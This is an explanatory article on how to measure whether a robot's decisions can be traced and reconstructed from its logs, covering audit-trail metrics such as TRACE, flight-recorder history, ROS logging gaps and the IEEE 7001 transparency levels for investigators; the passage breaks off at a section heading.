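# Measuring whether a robot's decisions can be traced and reconstructed

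## What it means to reconstruct a robot's decision

Reconstructing a robot's decision means using surviving records to find out what the robot sensed, what it did and why it chose that action over others. Accident investigators need to do this when a robot has hurt someone. Certifiers and regulators have to judge beforehand whether such an investigation could succeed. Reconstruction has become harder as robots have moved out of safety cages into warehouses, hospitals and homes, and as neural networks have taken over much of their perception and decision-making. A network uses millions of numerical parameters to turn camera images into a command, and a printout of those parameters is almost useless to an investigator.

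*Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (Temel, 2026) describes a worker colliding with a warehouse robot that stopped without warning. It argues that investigators often cannot explain such a stop because the robot preserves no chain of evidence between its sensor readings and its command. A worker walking behind the robot could not tell whether someone had stepped into the aisle ahead, the software had mistaken a reflection for a person, or a program had crashed and the brakes had come on as a precaution. Each of these causes calls for a different repair.

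### One decision cycle

At its simplest, a robot senses, decides and sends commands to its actuators, the motors and other parts that move it. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) describe all robots this way in *Robot Accident Investigation*, but acknowledge that this simplifies a complex set of connected systems. One pass from sensor readings to a command is a *decision cycle*. Temel's simulated warehouse robot runs ten cycles a second, and his design divides each cycle into four steps that can each add data to a log.

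Perception comes first. A laser scanner returns a cloud of points, and the software groups some of them into a cluster and labels it "pedestrian". A sparse log would keep only the label. Temel's design also keeps the estimated position, the confidence in each possible label, and a list of the sensors that contributed, with each sensor's weight and the region of the scan or image used. The underlying readings are called the *sensor evidence*.

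The software then combines its detections into an estimate of the surroundings, which engineers call a belief state. It includes things no sensor measures directly, such as whether an aisle is passable or where a person is heading. Temel stores the belief state as a graph with arrows from each detection to whatever the software inferred from it, with probabilities attached. If the log omitted this step, an investigator could see that the robot had detected a pedestrian but not what probability of a collision the software had calculated.

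The software then compares possible actions, such as continuing, slowing down or stopping, and chooses one. The log can record only the chosen action, or also the rejected ones and the conditions under which each would have been chosen. Finally, the software sends the command to the motors. The log needs to record both the command and the movement that followed, because a wheel can seize without a command to stop.

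In the one worked entry Temel gives, the software detected a worker at 1.5 metres and selected a stop. The logged reason was a pedestrian at that distance with a collision risk of 0.70. The entry also recorded that the robot would have slowed if the distance had been at least 2.0 metres, and would have continued if the risk had been below 0.2. The graph ran from laser scan to point cluster, classification, distance, risk and then action. Few investigators of real robots have probably had this much detail. But the warehouse, the worker and the sensors were all simulated in a Python program, and the entry contains only what the software recorded about its own operation.

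### What it did, on what evidence, and why

An *audit trail* is a time-ordered series of such entries, covering what the robot sensed, decided and did. An investigator can use it to try to answer three questions, each harder than the last.

To reconstruct a robot's decision, an investigator has to establish what the robot did, which evidence it used, and why it chose that action over another. A record of commands and measured movements is normally enough to establish what it did. Identifying the evidence it used takes more than a list of the evidence it had, because the log may include a camera frame that the software discarded or that arrived too late for the cycle in question. To explain the choice, the investigator needs to know the alternatives and what decided between them. A log can fully record what the robot did and still contain none of this information.

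*Traceability* means that each factor in a decision can be followed back to recorded sensor evidence. In the example, the stop can be traced to the risk of 0.70, the risk to the distance, and the distance to a particular scan. *Reconstructability* means that the log contains enough information to answer a stated question about a past decision. It always depends on the question, since a log that shows when the brakes came on may not show why.

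A robot's *rationale* is the reason its own software writes into the log for an action. Like any explanation, a rationale can be good in two separate ways. *Faithfulness* is how accurately it describes the process that produced the action, and *plausibility* is how convincing a person finds it. Suppose a fault stopped the robot while a worker was in view, and a separate routine then used the list of detections to write that the robot stopped for the worker. That rationale would be plausible but unfaithful. Catching the discrepancy requires *ground truth*, the known correct answer against which an explanation or a reconstruction is checked. An engineer who plants a fault in a simulator has ground truth, but usually nobody has it after a real collision.

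These questions about the robot cover only part of an accident inquiry. Winfield and colleagues organise an investigation around what happened, why, and what to change to prevent a recurrence. The answers may involve a cleaning schedule or a wireless network as easily as the robot's software.

### When a log can answer a question

It is possible to say exactly when a record is good enough. Consider every way the relevant minutes could have gone, inside the robot and around it, and call each one a history. A history includes the sensor readings, the state of the software, the people in the aisle and any fault. The logging system maps each history *h* to a record *L(h)*, which is whatever ends up in storage. A question maps each history to its correct answer, *Q(h)*. The log can answer the question if and only if, for every pair of possible histories *h* and *h′*,

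*L(h) = L(h′)* implies *Q(h) = Q(h′)*.

A question about a robot's decision can be answered from its record only if all histories that leave the same record give the same answer. The answer is then a function of the record, and an investigator could in principle look it up in a table. If two histories leave the same record but give different answers, even a skilled investigator who has only the record cannot determine the answer, and can at most say which history was more likely to begin with.

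The warehouse stop shows how this works. Here are four possible histories and what three logs of increasing richness would hold for each.

| History | Commands only | Commands and detections | Commands, detections and raw scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worker is ahead; the software calculates a high risk and chooses to stop | Stop | Stop; pedestrian | Stop; pedestrian; scan of a person |
| A reflection passes for a worker; the software calculates a high risk and chooses to stop | Stop | Stop; pedestrian | Stop; pedestrian; scan of a reflection |
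| The aisle is empty; a software fault triggers the stop | Stop | Stop; nothing detected | Stop; nothing detected; scan of an empty aisle |
| A worker is ahead; a software fault triggers the stop before the risk calculation runs | Stop | Stop; pedestrian | Stop; pedestrian; scan of a person |

If the robot logs only commands, all four histories produce the same record. That record shows that the software issued a stop command, as it did in all four, but not whether a pedestrian or a fault caused the stop. Logging detections as well distinguishes the fault in the empty aisle from the other histories, and adding raw scans reveals the reflection, provided that an expert can tell a reflection from a person in the scan.

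The first and last histories are identical in every column. In both, a worker was there and the software detected the worker correctly, but in one of them this had nothing to do with the stop. An investigator with the richest of these logs would very probably attribute the stop to the worker, and would sometimes be wrong. To tell the two histories apart, the investigator would need a record of the decision itself, such as the calculated risk or an entry identifying the process that issued the command.

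Adding fields to a log can only distinguish more histories from one another, so in theory any question that could be answered from the log before can still be answered. But storage is limited, and Winfield and colleagues note that recorders overwrite their oldest data when they fill up. A flight recorder typically keeps 17 to 25 hours of data, and a car's event recorder as little as 30 seconds. Unless storage also grows, recording more data in each cycle means the log covers less time.

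Evidence from outside the log may also help distinguish between possible histories, just as another log record might. The same paper describes a fictional accident in which an elderly woman, Rose, falls at home and her assistance robot raises no alarm. The robot's data contain no entry for a fall, which on its own would be consistent with nobody having fallen. Rose and her neighbour both say that she fell, so the missing entry becomes evidence that the robot failed to detect it. The data also show faulty sensor readings, but the likely cause emerges only from the cleaner's account of wiping the robot down with disinfectant.

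The formal condition's weakness is that it depends on a complete list of possible histories. Anyone who leaves the last row off the table will wrongly conclude that commands, detections and raw scans are enough. Control engineers met this problem decades ago in heating systems and car engines, and responded by writing the list down as a mathematical model. *Diagnosability of discrete-event systems* (Sampath, Sengupta and colleagues, 1995) supplied the standard definition of diagnosability. A discrete-event system is a machine described by a set of states and the events that move it between them. Sensors detect some events and miss others, including the faults of interest. *On the history of diagnosability and opacity in discrete event systems* (Lafortune, Lin and Hadjicostis, 2018) describes one early example, the heating part of a building's ventilation system, where a valve could stick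 or a pump could fail and the only sensors measured flow and pump pressure.

A fault is diagnosable in such a system if there is some number *n* such that, once the fault has occurred and at least *n* further events have followed, every sequence of events that would have produced the same observations also contains the fault. This is the condition on logs applied to the question "did the fault occur?", with two changes. First, the observer may have to wait for up to *n* events after the fault to be certain that it occurred. Second, the observer need not be able to rule the fault out at every moment when it has not occurred, although an investigator would want that too.

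The method for refuting diagnosability also applies directly to reconstructing a robot's decision. One looks for two sequences with identical observations, one without the fault and one that continues arbitrarily long after it. Lafortune and colleagues report that researchers found in the early 2000s how to run this search in polynomial time by pairing the model with a copy of itself. They also describe opacity, a strong form of non-diagnosability used to express security and privacy requirements, where the designer wants the observer to stay in doubt.

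The scheme still works when sensors sometimes fail to report. *A Uniform Framework for Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems with Unreliable Sensors* (2022) includes the sensor's output in the history, so a dropped reading is treated as another possible event. A robot that steers by a neural network reading camera images is a harder case. An engineer can list the modest number of states in a heating system, but such a robot has no comparable model, or none small enough to search. So for now, the condition is more useful as a definition of success than as a procedure for checking it. The condition can also be used to show that a log is inadequate, which takes only one pair of histories that violates it.

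### From flight recorders to the ethical black box

Aviation faced the same problem when investigating crashes. *Aviation Recorder Overview* (Grossi, 2006), a history from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reports that regulators twice called for a flight recorder in the 1940s and twice withdrew the rule because no suitable device existed. *Black box flight recorder*, from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, credits David Warren with inventing the device in 1953, after a series of unexplained crashes of the Comet airliner. He wanted to preserve what the crew said up to the moment of the accident. The 1957 US rule, which stayed in force, required a record of altitude, airspeed, heading and vertical acceleration over time. Early recorders scratched these as lines on metal foil that advanced about six inches an hour, so a whole accident could take up a tenth of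 an inch.

From four values, an investigator can learn how an aircraft moved but very little about what moved it. A shortage of recorded data also complicated the investigation of USAir flight 427, which crashed near Pittsburgh in September 1994, killing all 132 people aboard. The Boeing 737's rudder had swung fully to the left, either because the pilots commanded it or because a jammed valve drove it against their command. According to the NTSB, the flight data recorder held only 11 parameters, and the investigation needed an extremely long series of tests. AVweb's *USAir 427*, which summarizes the parties' views, reports Boeing's position that the recorder information could not prove definitive events.

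The same record fit two histories, so the NTSB used other evidence to decide between them. The FAA (2022), the US aviation regulator, lists findings based on the cockpit voice recorder, computer simulation and data on human performance. This evidence did not support a crew holding full left rudder for more than 20 seconds until impact. Even so, the NTSB concluded only that the rudder "most likely" moved opposite to the pilots' command. Grossi writes that after this crash and an earlier one, the NTSB asked for recorders that capture both the crew's control inputs and the resulting movement of the control surfaces. A 1997 rule required both and set a minimum of 88 parameters for the newest aircraft.

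The idea reached robotics twenty years later. Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, proposed that robots and autonomous systems carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder, which would continuously log sensor data and relevant internal status data. They argued that it would be critical to discovering why and how a robot caused an accident, and so to establishing who was responsible. The word "ethical" refers to the duty to fit one. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, turned the proposal into a draft standard. Under it, the recorder logs sensor data, the commanded and actual positions of the actuators, and the robot's decisions, "ideally with the reasons for those decisions". Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that recording cannot disturb the robot.

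The last item on the list has no real counterpart in an aircraft. A flight recorder captures what the pilots did with the controls, but only those reasons they spoke aloud. A robot's decisions are made in software, which can in principle record its intermediate steps, though the record may not give the true reason for a decision.

### Four views of what to measure

Engineers, regulators and investigators measure this in different ways. Some score the log itself by counting how many decisions have their evidence, alternatives and rationale on file, as in Temel's percentages. Standards bodies and lawmakers prefer to specify which records a machine must keep and then check that it keeps them. Others use *replay*, which feeds the recorded inputs back into the robot's software to see whether it makes the same decision. Another approach is to give people the evidence and see whether they can find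 out what happened. Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) tried this in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* by staging an accident for volunteer investigators.

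## Counting what the log contains

The easiest way to measure whether anyone could reconstruct a robot's decisions is to score the log itself. A program checks whether each decision cycle has the expected entries and reports the percentage that do. This doesn't require an accident, volunteer investigators or access to the neural network. A manufacturer can run the program on every software release, and a certifier can use it to compare two competing robots. If an update stops a robot from logging the actions it rejected, the score drops at the next test, whereas without the score an investigator might not discover the loss until after somebody had been hurt.

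A count can also expose an inadequate log before an accident. An engineer could have spotted the gaps in USAir flight 427's recorder in advance by comparing its short parameter list with the questions investigators would ask after a rudder accident. A high score is much harder to interpret, because its meaning depends on what the program counts and who decided what it should look for.

### TRACE and its four scores

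Temel built his warehouse design, TRACE (Transparent Reasoning Architecture for Credible Execution), around scores of this kind. Its four layers, Semantic Perception, Belief Reasoning, Action Synthesis and Execution Verification, match the four steps of the decision cycle. The last layer also maintains the audit trail. TRACE wraps around a robot's existing software, which has to expose its detections, belief updates and candidate actions as well as its final command. Temel expects most modern robots to keep these already, for debugging. A single network that turns camera images directly into motor commands would have few of these to expose.

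In every cycle TRACE writes one record:

*T* = ⟨*t*, *E*, *B*, *a*, *δ*, *flags*⟩

Here *t* is the time, *E* is the set of detected objects with the sensor evidence for each, *B* is the belief state, *a* is the chosen action, and *δ* is the deviation between intended and actual behaviour. The flags mark discrepancies. The entry for the action has four parts: the command, the alternatives, the rationale, and the conditions under which the robot would have acted differently.

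Temel computes four scores from these records. *Evidence traceability* is the share of the factors in a decision *d* that a documented chain connects to a sensor reading:

*ET(d)* = (factors with a documented chain to a sensor reading) ÷ (all factors in *d*)

*Partial traceability* gives credit for incomplete chains. For each factor it takes the number of levels that the log documents, divides by the number in a complete chain, and averages the results:

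*ETpartial(d)* = average over all factors of (levels documented ÷ levels in a complete chain)

*Temporal continuity* measures the completeness of the audit trail over a window of time:

*TC* = 1 − (total length of the gaps) ÷ (length of the window)

*Decision reconstructability* checks for three items:

*DR(d)* = [action in log] × [alternatives in log] × [rationale in log]

Each bracket equals 1 if the item is present and 0 if it is absent, so a cycle scores 1 only if the log has all three items. Temel reports the percentage of cycles that score 1.

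Suppose a robot stops and its software lists four factors in the decision: a pedestrian, the distance, the collision risk and the robot's own speed. The log links the first three to particular sensor readings. For the speed, it contains two of the three levels but lacks the sensor reading. Evidence traceability is then 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75. Partial traceability is (1 + 1 + 1 + ⅔) ÷ 4, or about 0.917. Decision reconstructability is 1 as long as the log contains the action, the alternatives and the rationale, regardless of how completely the factors are traced.

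Suppose the investigator looks at the 60 seconds before a collision and finds gaps that add up to 1.2 seconds. Temporal continuity is 0.98, whether the gaps are scattered through the minute or form one block just before the impact. A robot running ten cycles a second would have made twelve decisions during that block. Measured over an hour, the same loss gives a temporal continuity of 0.9997.

### The warehouse simulation

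Temel tested TRACE on a simulated robot with a laser scanner, a camera and ultrasonic sensors, in a warehouse of 50 by 30 metres. He ran 100 decision cycles in each of five scenarios: a clear path, a pedestrian crossing at medium distance, a pedestrian within two metres, several pedestrians at once, and a forklift on a collision course. At ten cycles a second, the 500 cycles cover 50 seconds of robot time.

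Temel injected failures into the logging at rates he chose. The camera was unavailable 12% of the time and the laser scanner 2%. Corruption broke 3% of the links between detections and evidence, and 2% of the arrows in the causal graph were not recorded. The simulator also truncated 2% of the rationales, and 2.5% of the counterfactual calculations timed out. He reports overall scores of 98.6% for evidence traceability, 99.0% for temporal continuity and 98.1% for decision reconstructability.

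Some of these results disagree with other numbers he gives. The table compares each overall score with the average of the five scenario scores and with the number of faulty records given in the text.

| Score | Overall figure | Average of the five scenarios | Faulty records in the text | Score those records imply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence traceability | 98.6% | 98.6% | 7 of 500 | 98.6% |
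| Temporal continuity | 99.0% | 99.8% | 5 of 500 | 99.0% |
| Decision reconstructability | 98.1% | 98.1% | 23 of 500 | 95.4% |

The largest discrepancy is in decision reconstructability, where 23 failures in 500 cycles are 4.6%, not 1.9%. Each cycle scores either 0 or 1, so 100 cycles can only yield a whole percentage, yet Temel gives 96.6% for the clear-path scenario. His numbers would fit a graded score in which each incomplete record lost about two-fifths of its credit, but he defines no such score. For continuity, he gives 100% for four scenarios and 99% for the forklift scenario, which implies one missing record, but he reports five in the text.

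The traceability figures have smaller problems. Partial traceability can never fall below full traceability, because a fully traced factor counts fully in both formulas. In the pedestrian-crossing scenario, however, full traceability is 99.0% and partial traceability is 0.98. The overall row in the table is also inconsistent with the reported standard deviation. The 7 faulty cycles can lower the average by 1.4 points only if every factor in all 7 lost its chain. The standard deviation between cycles would then be about 11.7 points, but Temel reports 7.0. His discussion of limitations also puts the share of decisions with incomplete traceability at 2%, although 7 faulty cycles would make it 1.4%. Finally, he overstates the system's overhead, describing 0.1 milliseconds per cycle as about 1% of the time available. A cycle lasts 100 milliseconds, so the true share is 0.1%.

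An author could correct all of this in an afternoon, but the dependence on the injected failures is more serious. If truncated rationales and timeouts occur independently at 2% and 2.5%, they spoil about 22 records in 500, and the simulation produced 23. The reconstructability result therefore mostly reflects the failure rates Temel set. Halving them would have raised the score without any change to the architecture. Traceability depends less directly on these rates, because a factor counts as traced if at least one documented chain survives. A detection based on both laser and camera keeps its full score after the laser link breaks, even if the laser reading was the one that mattered.

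Temel compares TRACE with three established ways of explaining a neural network's output. LIME explains one prediction by varying its input slightly and fitting a simple model to the network's responses. SHAP divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs using a rule from game theory. Attention weights, which some networks compute as they run, indicate how heavily the network weighted each part of its input. Temel puts evidence traceability at 25–30% for LIME, 30–35% for SHAP and 20–25% for attention weights. He estimated these ranges from each method's design and did not run the methods on the warehouse scenarios.

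LIME and SHAP also receive 0% for continuity because they explain single predictions and keep nothing from one to the next. An engineer could run SHAP in every cycle and save the output, which would remove most of that difference. The comparison mainly shows that explanation methods are not loggers, as Temel more or less acknowledges when he calls the gap architectural. Comparing TRACE with an ordinary robot log of sensor readings, detections and commands would have been more informative.

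### What a high score leaves open

Evidence traceability divides by the number of factors that influenced the decision, but the scoring program can count only the factors that the robot's own software listed. In the example above, deleting the badly traced speed from the list raises the score from 0.75 to 1. A manufacturer that needs a good score to win a contract therefore has a reason to declare few factors. Factors can also be left out by accident. Many machines have a watchdog, a timer that cuts the motors when the software stops responding. If the programmer never registered the watchdog as a factor, a log could score 1 for a stop that the watchdog caused.

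Temel introduces decision reconstructability as a measure of whether an independent engineer can determine which action the robot took, what else it considered and why it preferred that action, but the formula checks only that three fields are present. A rationale copied from a template would pass, and so would a false one that named a worker as the cause of a stop when the real cause was a fault. Someone has to test the software to find out whether a recorded rationale produced the action.

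Temel concedes much of this. He writes that his metrics do not establish whether investigators would find the reconstructions useful, and he plans studies with incident investigators and trials on physical robots. His simulated sensors leave out the synchronization problems and communication delays of real hardware. The overhead might differ on a robot's onboard computer, and the storage estimates are theoretical. He also warns that the decisions with incomplete traceability may include the safety-critical ones. He does not mention the self-declared list of factors as a limitation.

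The warning about safety-critical decisions deserves more weight than an average score gives it. Temel attributes the missing records to write timeouts under high load, and the only scenario with less than full continuity is the forklift on a collision course. A gap of one record in one simulation is weak evidence, but a robot's computer may well be busiest when the most is happening around it, so losses could cluster in the seconds an investigator needs.

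TRACE's scores are therefore most useful as an alarm. If traceability fell from 99% to 80% between two releases, an engineer would know that something had broken. But a court could not infer from a steady 99% that the log was true, or that the missing 1% was harmless.

### Gaps, repeats and lost messages

Gaps are hard to define in logs from physical robots, even though temporal continuity looks like the most straightforward of the four scores. Smitterberg and Chen (2026), in *A Practical Proprioceptive Data Collection Utility for the Unitree GO1*, examined 58 minutes of data in 51 recordings from a four-legged research robot. Their original logger added a row every 2 milliseconds, but the robot sent a new state only about every 20 milliseconds. As a result, 90.3% of the 1.6 million rows repeat the previous row exactly across all 73 sensor channels.

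Two of the recordings contain stalls, one of 10.5 seconds and one of 49.4 seconds, in which no new state appears. If the logger kept polling through the longer stall, it wrote nearly 25,000 rows with new timestamps but stale data. A program that searched for missing rows would not have detected the stall. Smitterberg and Chen have since changed the logger so that it writes a row only when a new packet arrives, and stores a running packet count along with counts of lost and corrupted packets. A lost packet now leaves a jump in the numbering. The old recordings lack these counts, so nobody can tell from them whether the robot, the network or the laptop caused a stall.

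The opposite problem arises in a dataset by Klein and Jeong (2026), in *Autonomous mobile robot operations in production logistics*. They recorded one mobile robot carrying boxes between stations in a Stockholm laboratory over nine eight-hour shifts. Their system polled the robot's state at a fixed rate but stored it only when a reported value had changed. A robot waiting at a station can therefore leave a gap in the log although no data are missing. Without adjustment, Temel's formula would lower this log's score for such gaps and raise the score of the four-legged robot's log for its repeated entries. Measuring continuity therefore requires knowing the logger's rule for writing an entry. A regular "still running" entry would also help to distinguish a robot whose state has not changed from a logger that has stopped working.

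Klein and Jeong also show that a record can be useful without containing the robot's reasoning. Their tables link transport jobs to their component operations, 19,352 events from the dispatching software and 140,386 observations of the robot. They suggest that an analyst can use these links to work out whether a job was late because of a delayed release, a long wait at a station, an obstruction or a detour to charge. A fixed set of rules dispatched the jobs, so the reasons for those decisions are already known, which would not be true if a neural network had made them.

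Even a log with fresh entries and no gaps may differ from what the robot's software received. Many robots run on ROS 2, a version of the Robot Operating System, in which one program publishes messages under a topic name and others subscribe to them. The standard recorder, rosbag2, is another subscriber and receives its own copy of the messages. *ros2probe* (2026), which introduces a rival recorder, reports a test that deliberately dropped 10% of network packets between a publishing laptop and a receiving one. The original subscriber missed 9.2% of the messages and rosbag2 missed 11.1%, so judging by the counts alone, the recording looked close to what the subscriber received.

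Rosbag2 and the subscriber had missed different messages. The recording contained 91% of the messages that the subscriber never received. An investigator who found a laser scan in such a log would naturally assume that the robot's software had received it too. This matters for traceability because a documented chain can lead to a sensor reading that is in the log but never reached the program that made the decision.

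Recording can also cause message loss. In one test, the publisher sent about 830 megabits a second of camera, laser and other data over a wired gigabit link, using a setting that does not resend lost messages. The subscriber lost nothing when no recorder was running. When rosbag2 recorded every topic, the extra copies overloaded the link and the subscriber lost 75.5% of its messages. On lighter workloads with the same link and setting, rosbag2 caused no loss. *ros2probe* proposes a recorder that reads the packets already arriving at the subscriber's computer. In these tests, it missed the same messages as the subscriber and caused no additional loss.

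### Finer counts and longer chains

Developers of software agents, AI programs that query databases or send messages on a user's behalf, face a similar problem. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) separates two measures of completeness. Action coverage rate is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record, and record fidelity is the share of required fields that are preserved for each recorded action. If a log notes a database call but omits the query, the call is covered but its record has poor fidelity. A robot's log entry reading "obstacle detected" without a position would have the same defect.

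Nian and colleagues also prove a small result about rules. Suppose a robot must slow down within two metres of a person. An auditor with a log can reach one of three verdicts: the robot complied, it violated the rule, or the question is undecidable from the log. If checking the rule requires a field, such as the distance to the person, and none of the relevant entries contain it, the verdict is always "undecidable", however many events the log holds. Nian and colleagues say that the result is not deep. It follows from the general condition on logs, but it gives a certifier a test that a program can run on each rule.

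Their framework also grades protection against tampering. At level 0 anyone can change entries undetected, and at level 1 nobody can delete or reorder them. At level 2 a cryptographic hash (a short digest that changes if the entry does) links each entry to the one before. Level 3 adds digital signatures, so an outsider can verify the record without relying on the system that produced it. Temel calls his audit records immutable, but none of his four scores would change if someone rewrote a rationale after an accident. Nian and colleagues measured a median overhead of 8.3 milliseconds for checking each action beforehand and writing a tamper-evident record. That would fit within TRACE's 100-millisecond cycle but not within a 2-millisecond control loop, so a fast robot would have to do this work outside the loop.

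A field may also be missing for either of two reasons, and a single percentage does not distinguish between them. Sometimes the logger fails to write the field, as with the truncated rationales in the warehouse simulation. Sometimes the format has no place for it, so every record lacks it. Solozobov (2026), in *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions*, classifies each property of a decision as fully fillable, partially fillable, structurally unfillable or opaque. He applied this scheme to the trace formats of six software-agent platforms and found strict completeness ranging from 42.9% (three of seven properties) to 85.7% (six of seven). The agent's reasoning was the property missing across platforms. The evidence is thin, with one annotator and one worked example per platform, and the examples came with his own software rather than from agents in use. But the distinction also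 applies to robots. Temel's experiment tested only occasional failures to write a field, in a format that had a place for everything he scored.

TRACE's chains end at a sensor reading, but a robot's decision also depends on things that existed before it was switched on. A robot may stop because its map shows a wall that builders removed last year. *Replicable Simulation-Based Robot Validation through Provenance* (2026) traces these earlier inputs for robots tested in simulation. It links files, tools and activities in one graph using PROV-O, an established vocabulary for stating what was derived from what and by whom. An engineer can query the graph to find which floor-plan model an occupancy grid, the map of free and blocked space, was derived from.

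*Open, Reproducible and Trustworthy Robot-Based Experiments with Virtual Labs* (2025) describes RobAuditor, a plug-in that interprets a robot's execution traces as a connected account of its activities, checks whether its tasks succeeded and generates a concise audit trail. Investigators would probably welcome this summary, but they would also need the original traces, because a mistake in the interpretation would otherwise become part of the evidence.

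### Lists that the robot does not write

The obvious way to fix a self-declared list of factors is to have someone else write it. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) does this for tests of software agents by starting from the claim an evaluator wants to make. Its metric scores how fully someone can use the recorded evidence to recover the properties of the decision that the claim depends on. This is close to reconstructability in the strict sense, because the required fields follow from a stated question.

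For robots, *EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) specifies in advance which audit links each test scenario must leave in the log, such as a link from an action to the check that permitted it. In the worked example, a kitchen robot has to move a mug that it cannot see. One version opens a cabinet that requires a supervisor's approval, finds the mug and completes the task. It scores 0.6 for audit completeness because its log contains no decision about whether it was allowed to open the cabinet. Another version requests approval, receives it after 1.2 seconds, logs each step and scores 1.0. Because the required links are fixed in advance, neither version could raise its score by declaring fewer of them.

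The experiment revealed less than the example. Qin and colleagues ran four planning systems through 125 scenarios in a household simulator, including 25 about restricted actions. On those 25, three systems averaged 0 for audit completeness and the fourth averaged 1. The researchers had given only the fourth a trace logger, so the score confirmed only that the logger was there. Two of the other systems were simplified imitations of published planners. The researchers also injected logging gaps into some scenarios to make a perfect record impossible. Since the fourth system still averaged 1, either no such gap occurred in these 25 scenarios or the score didn't detect it.

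*A Benchmark and Layered Evaluation Protocol for Evidence-Grounded Shared Belief Updating* (Bezerra and Yamazaki, 2026) specifies the correct evidence as well as the required entries. In each of its 350 synthetic scenarios, robots and sensors send reports about one object, which is either normal or anomalous. Some reports arrive late, contradict others or come from unreliable sources. A language model takes the growing set of reports as input and outputs a belief about the object, with citations to its evidence. Because the scenario generator determines which reports support or count against each conclusion, a program can penalise both missing and wrong citations.

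Bezerra and Yamazaki call their score for explanations citation coverage rather than faithfulness, because a model can cite the right report without having used it. They also found that one of their scores carried almost no information. All four models they tested scored 0.857 on whether the evidence supported the chosen action, although their agreement with the reference policy ranged from 0.149 to 0.215. The rule accepted either "verify" or "inspect" in 300 of the 350 scenarios, which is the same proportion, 0.857.

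Scoring every step exposed failures that a final score would have hidden. With three of the ways of presenting the reports, one model's beliefs were correct only 20–25% of the time after the third report, then recovered to 62–81% after the fourth. The models were small and the reports were text, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a robot would perform using its own sensors. The method needs a known correct answer at every step, so it can be used on a generated scenario but not on a warehouse accident.

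The answer key can be wrong even in a generated scenario. Before the main experiment, an independent expert worked through 35 steps without seeing the generator's answers and disagreed with the generator on six. Bezerra and Yamazaki traced all six disagreements to the way their specification handled ties between the two possible states. They corrected it and regenerated the scenarios, and the expert then accepted all 35.

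## Requiring certain records by standard and by law

The designer of a benchmark can specify in advance what a robot must log, but only in scenarios the designer has written. Standards bodies and lawmakers try to do the same for machines on sale by publishing a list of records that every manufacturer must keep to comply. Because the manufacturer doesn't write this list, it can't improve its result by leaving items out, whereas it can raise its TRACE scores by declaring fewer factors.

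Requiring certain records gives investigators a common minimum. Once they can read one maker's log, they can read another's and know what it should contain. SAE's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), a recommended practice from an engineering society, sets out common output formats and a minimum set of data elements for automated vehicles. One reason it provides is that when nobody is driving, the driving system could be the only source of information about a collision.

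Requiring specific records gives regulators a rule they can enforce. An inspector can check whether a recorder logs when the automated system took control, and can refuse approval if it doesn't. A requirement that logs be "transparent enough" would be harder to enforce, because experts could disagree about whether a log met it.

The drawback of a required list is that its drafters must choose what to record before the accidents happen. Their choice determines which data are kept, and so which questions investigators can later answer. Much therefore depends on what the drafters expect investigators to ask, as it did with the four values required by the US flight recorder rule of 1957.

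### IEEE 7001 and its ladder for investigators

IEEE 7001-2021 is a voluntary standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, from the engineers' association IEEE. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) described a draft of it in *IEEE P7001*. Transparency has no unit of measurement, so the drafters defined threshold levels from 0 (none) to 5 (the most achievable) for each of five groups of people: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each level is defined by a property, and an assessor only has to determine whether the robot demonstrably has it.

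The groups need different things, so a robot receives a separate result for each of the five. For users, level 1 requires a manual and level 3 requires a function that answers "why did you just do that?" For bystanders, level 1 requires the robot to identify itself as a machine. For lawyers and expert witnesses, level 2 requires access to an ethical risk assessment of the robot.

The levels for accident investigators come closest to specifying an audit trail. The table lists them in the abridged form that Winfield and colleagues published for robots. An added column applies each level to the warehouse robot that stopped without warning.

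| Level | What the robot or its designers must provide | What an investigator of the warehouse stop would gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A device that records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident, and can play them back | A view of the aisle, and of anyone in it |
| 2 | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs | The scans the robot received and the command to stop |
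| 3 | The same log in an existing open or industry format, with high-level decisions added | The software's decision to stop, readable with standard tools |
| 4 | The reasons for those decisions | The logged reason, such as a pedestrian at 1.5 metres |
| 5 | Tools that help investigators visualise the log | A faster way through the data |

The levels in this table are cumulative and level 3 requires a standard format, so a manufacturer that logs every decision and every reason in a private format stays at level 2. Winfield and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that no suitable standard format yet existed for robots in general, so few robots could have gone above level 2. To log reasons, as level 4 requires, the recorder also needs access to the control system's internal processes, which a robot's programming interface does not normally expose. An outside firm could fit a level 2 recorder to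 another company's robot, but would usually need the maker's help to log reasons.

The drafters deliberately made the requirements from level 2 upwards stricter than what they expected to find in most well-designed systems of the time. But a system complies with the standard as a whole if it reaches just level 1 for at least one of the five groups, so a robot with a user manual and no recorder would qualify. Winfield and colleagues call a bare statement of compliance misleading and want manufacturers to publish the results for all the groups. Without those results, a hospital's purchasing officer who reads "complies with IEEE 7001" in a brochure will not know that the robot scored 0 for investigators.

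The standard also does not specify which level a given robot should reach. Winfield and colleagues recommend deciding this through an ethical risk assessment, and give the example of a fictional company that makes robot vacuum cleaners for hospitals. The company chooses level 3 for investigators. It does not consider it essential to log the robot's reasons, because the robot has a limited number of behaviours and does not learn.

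That choice is debatable. Suppose the cleaner turns and hits a patient's walking frame. Its log would hold the sensor readings and the decision to turn, but not the reason, which might have been to avoid an obstacle, follow its cleaning pattern or go and recharge. An engineer could perhaps work out the reason from the fixed program and the recorded inputs. But if two rules could each have produced that turn from those inputs, the engineer could not tell which one did without an extra field in the log to record it.

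The standard's test also does not cover everything in its definition of transparency. The definition requires the information to be "honest", which Winfield and colleagues explain as neither false nor deceptive. The test establishes only whether the log contains reasons, so an assessor could award level 4 without finding out whether any of them were true. The working group debated whether a system should supply explanations as well as plain logs, because any interpretation the system generates could introduce bias or error. A logged reason is such an interpretation, so the entry that level 4 adds to level 3 is the least trustworthy in the log as well as the most useful.

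### A recorder format in which the decision is optional

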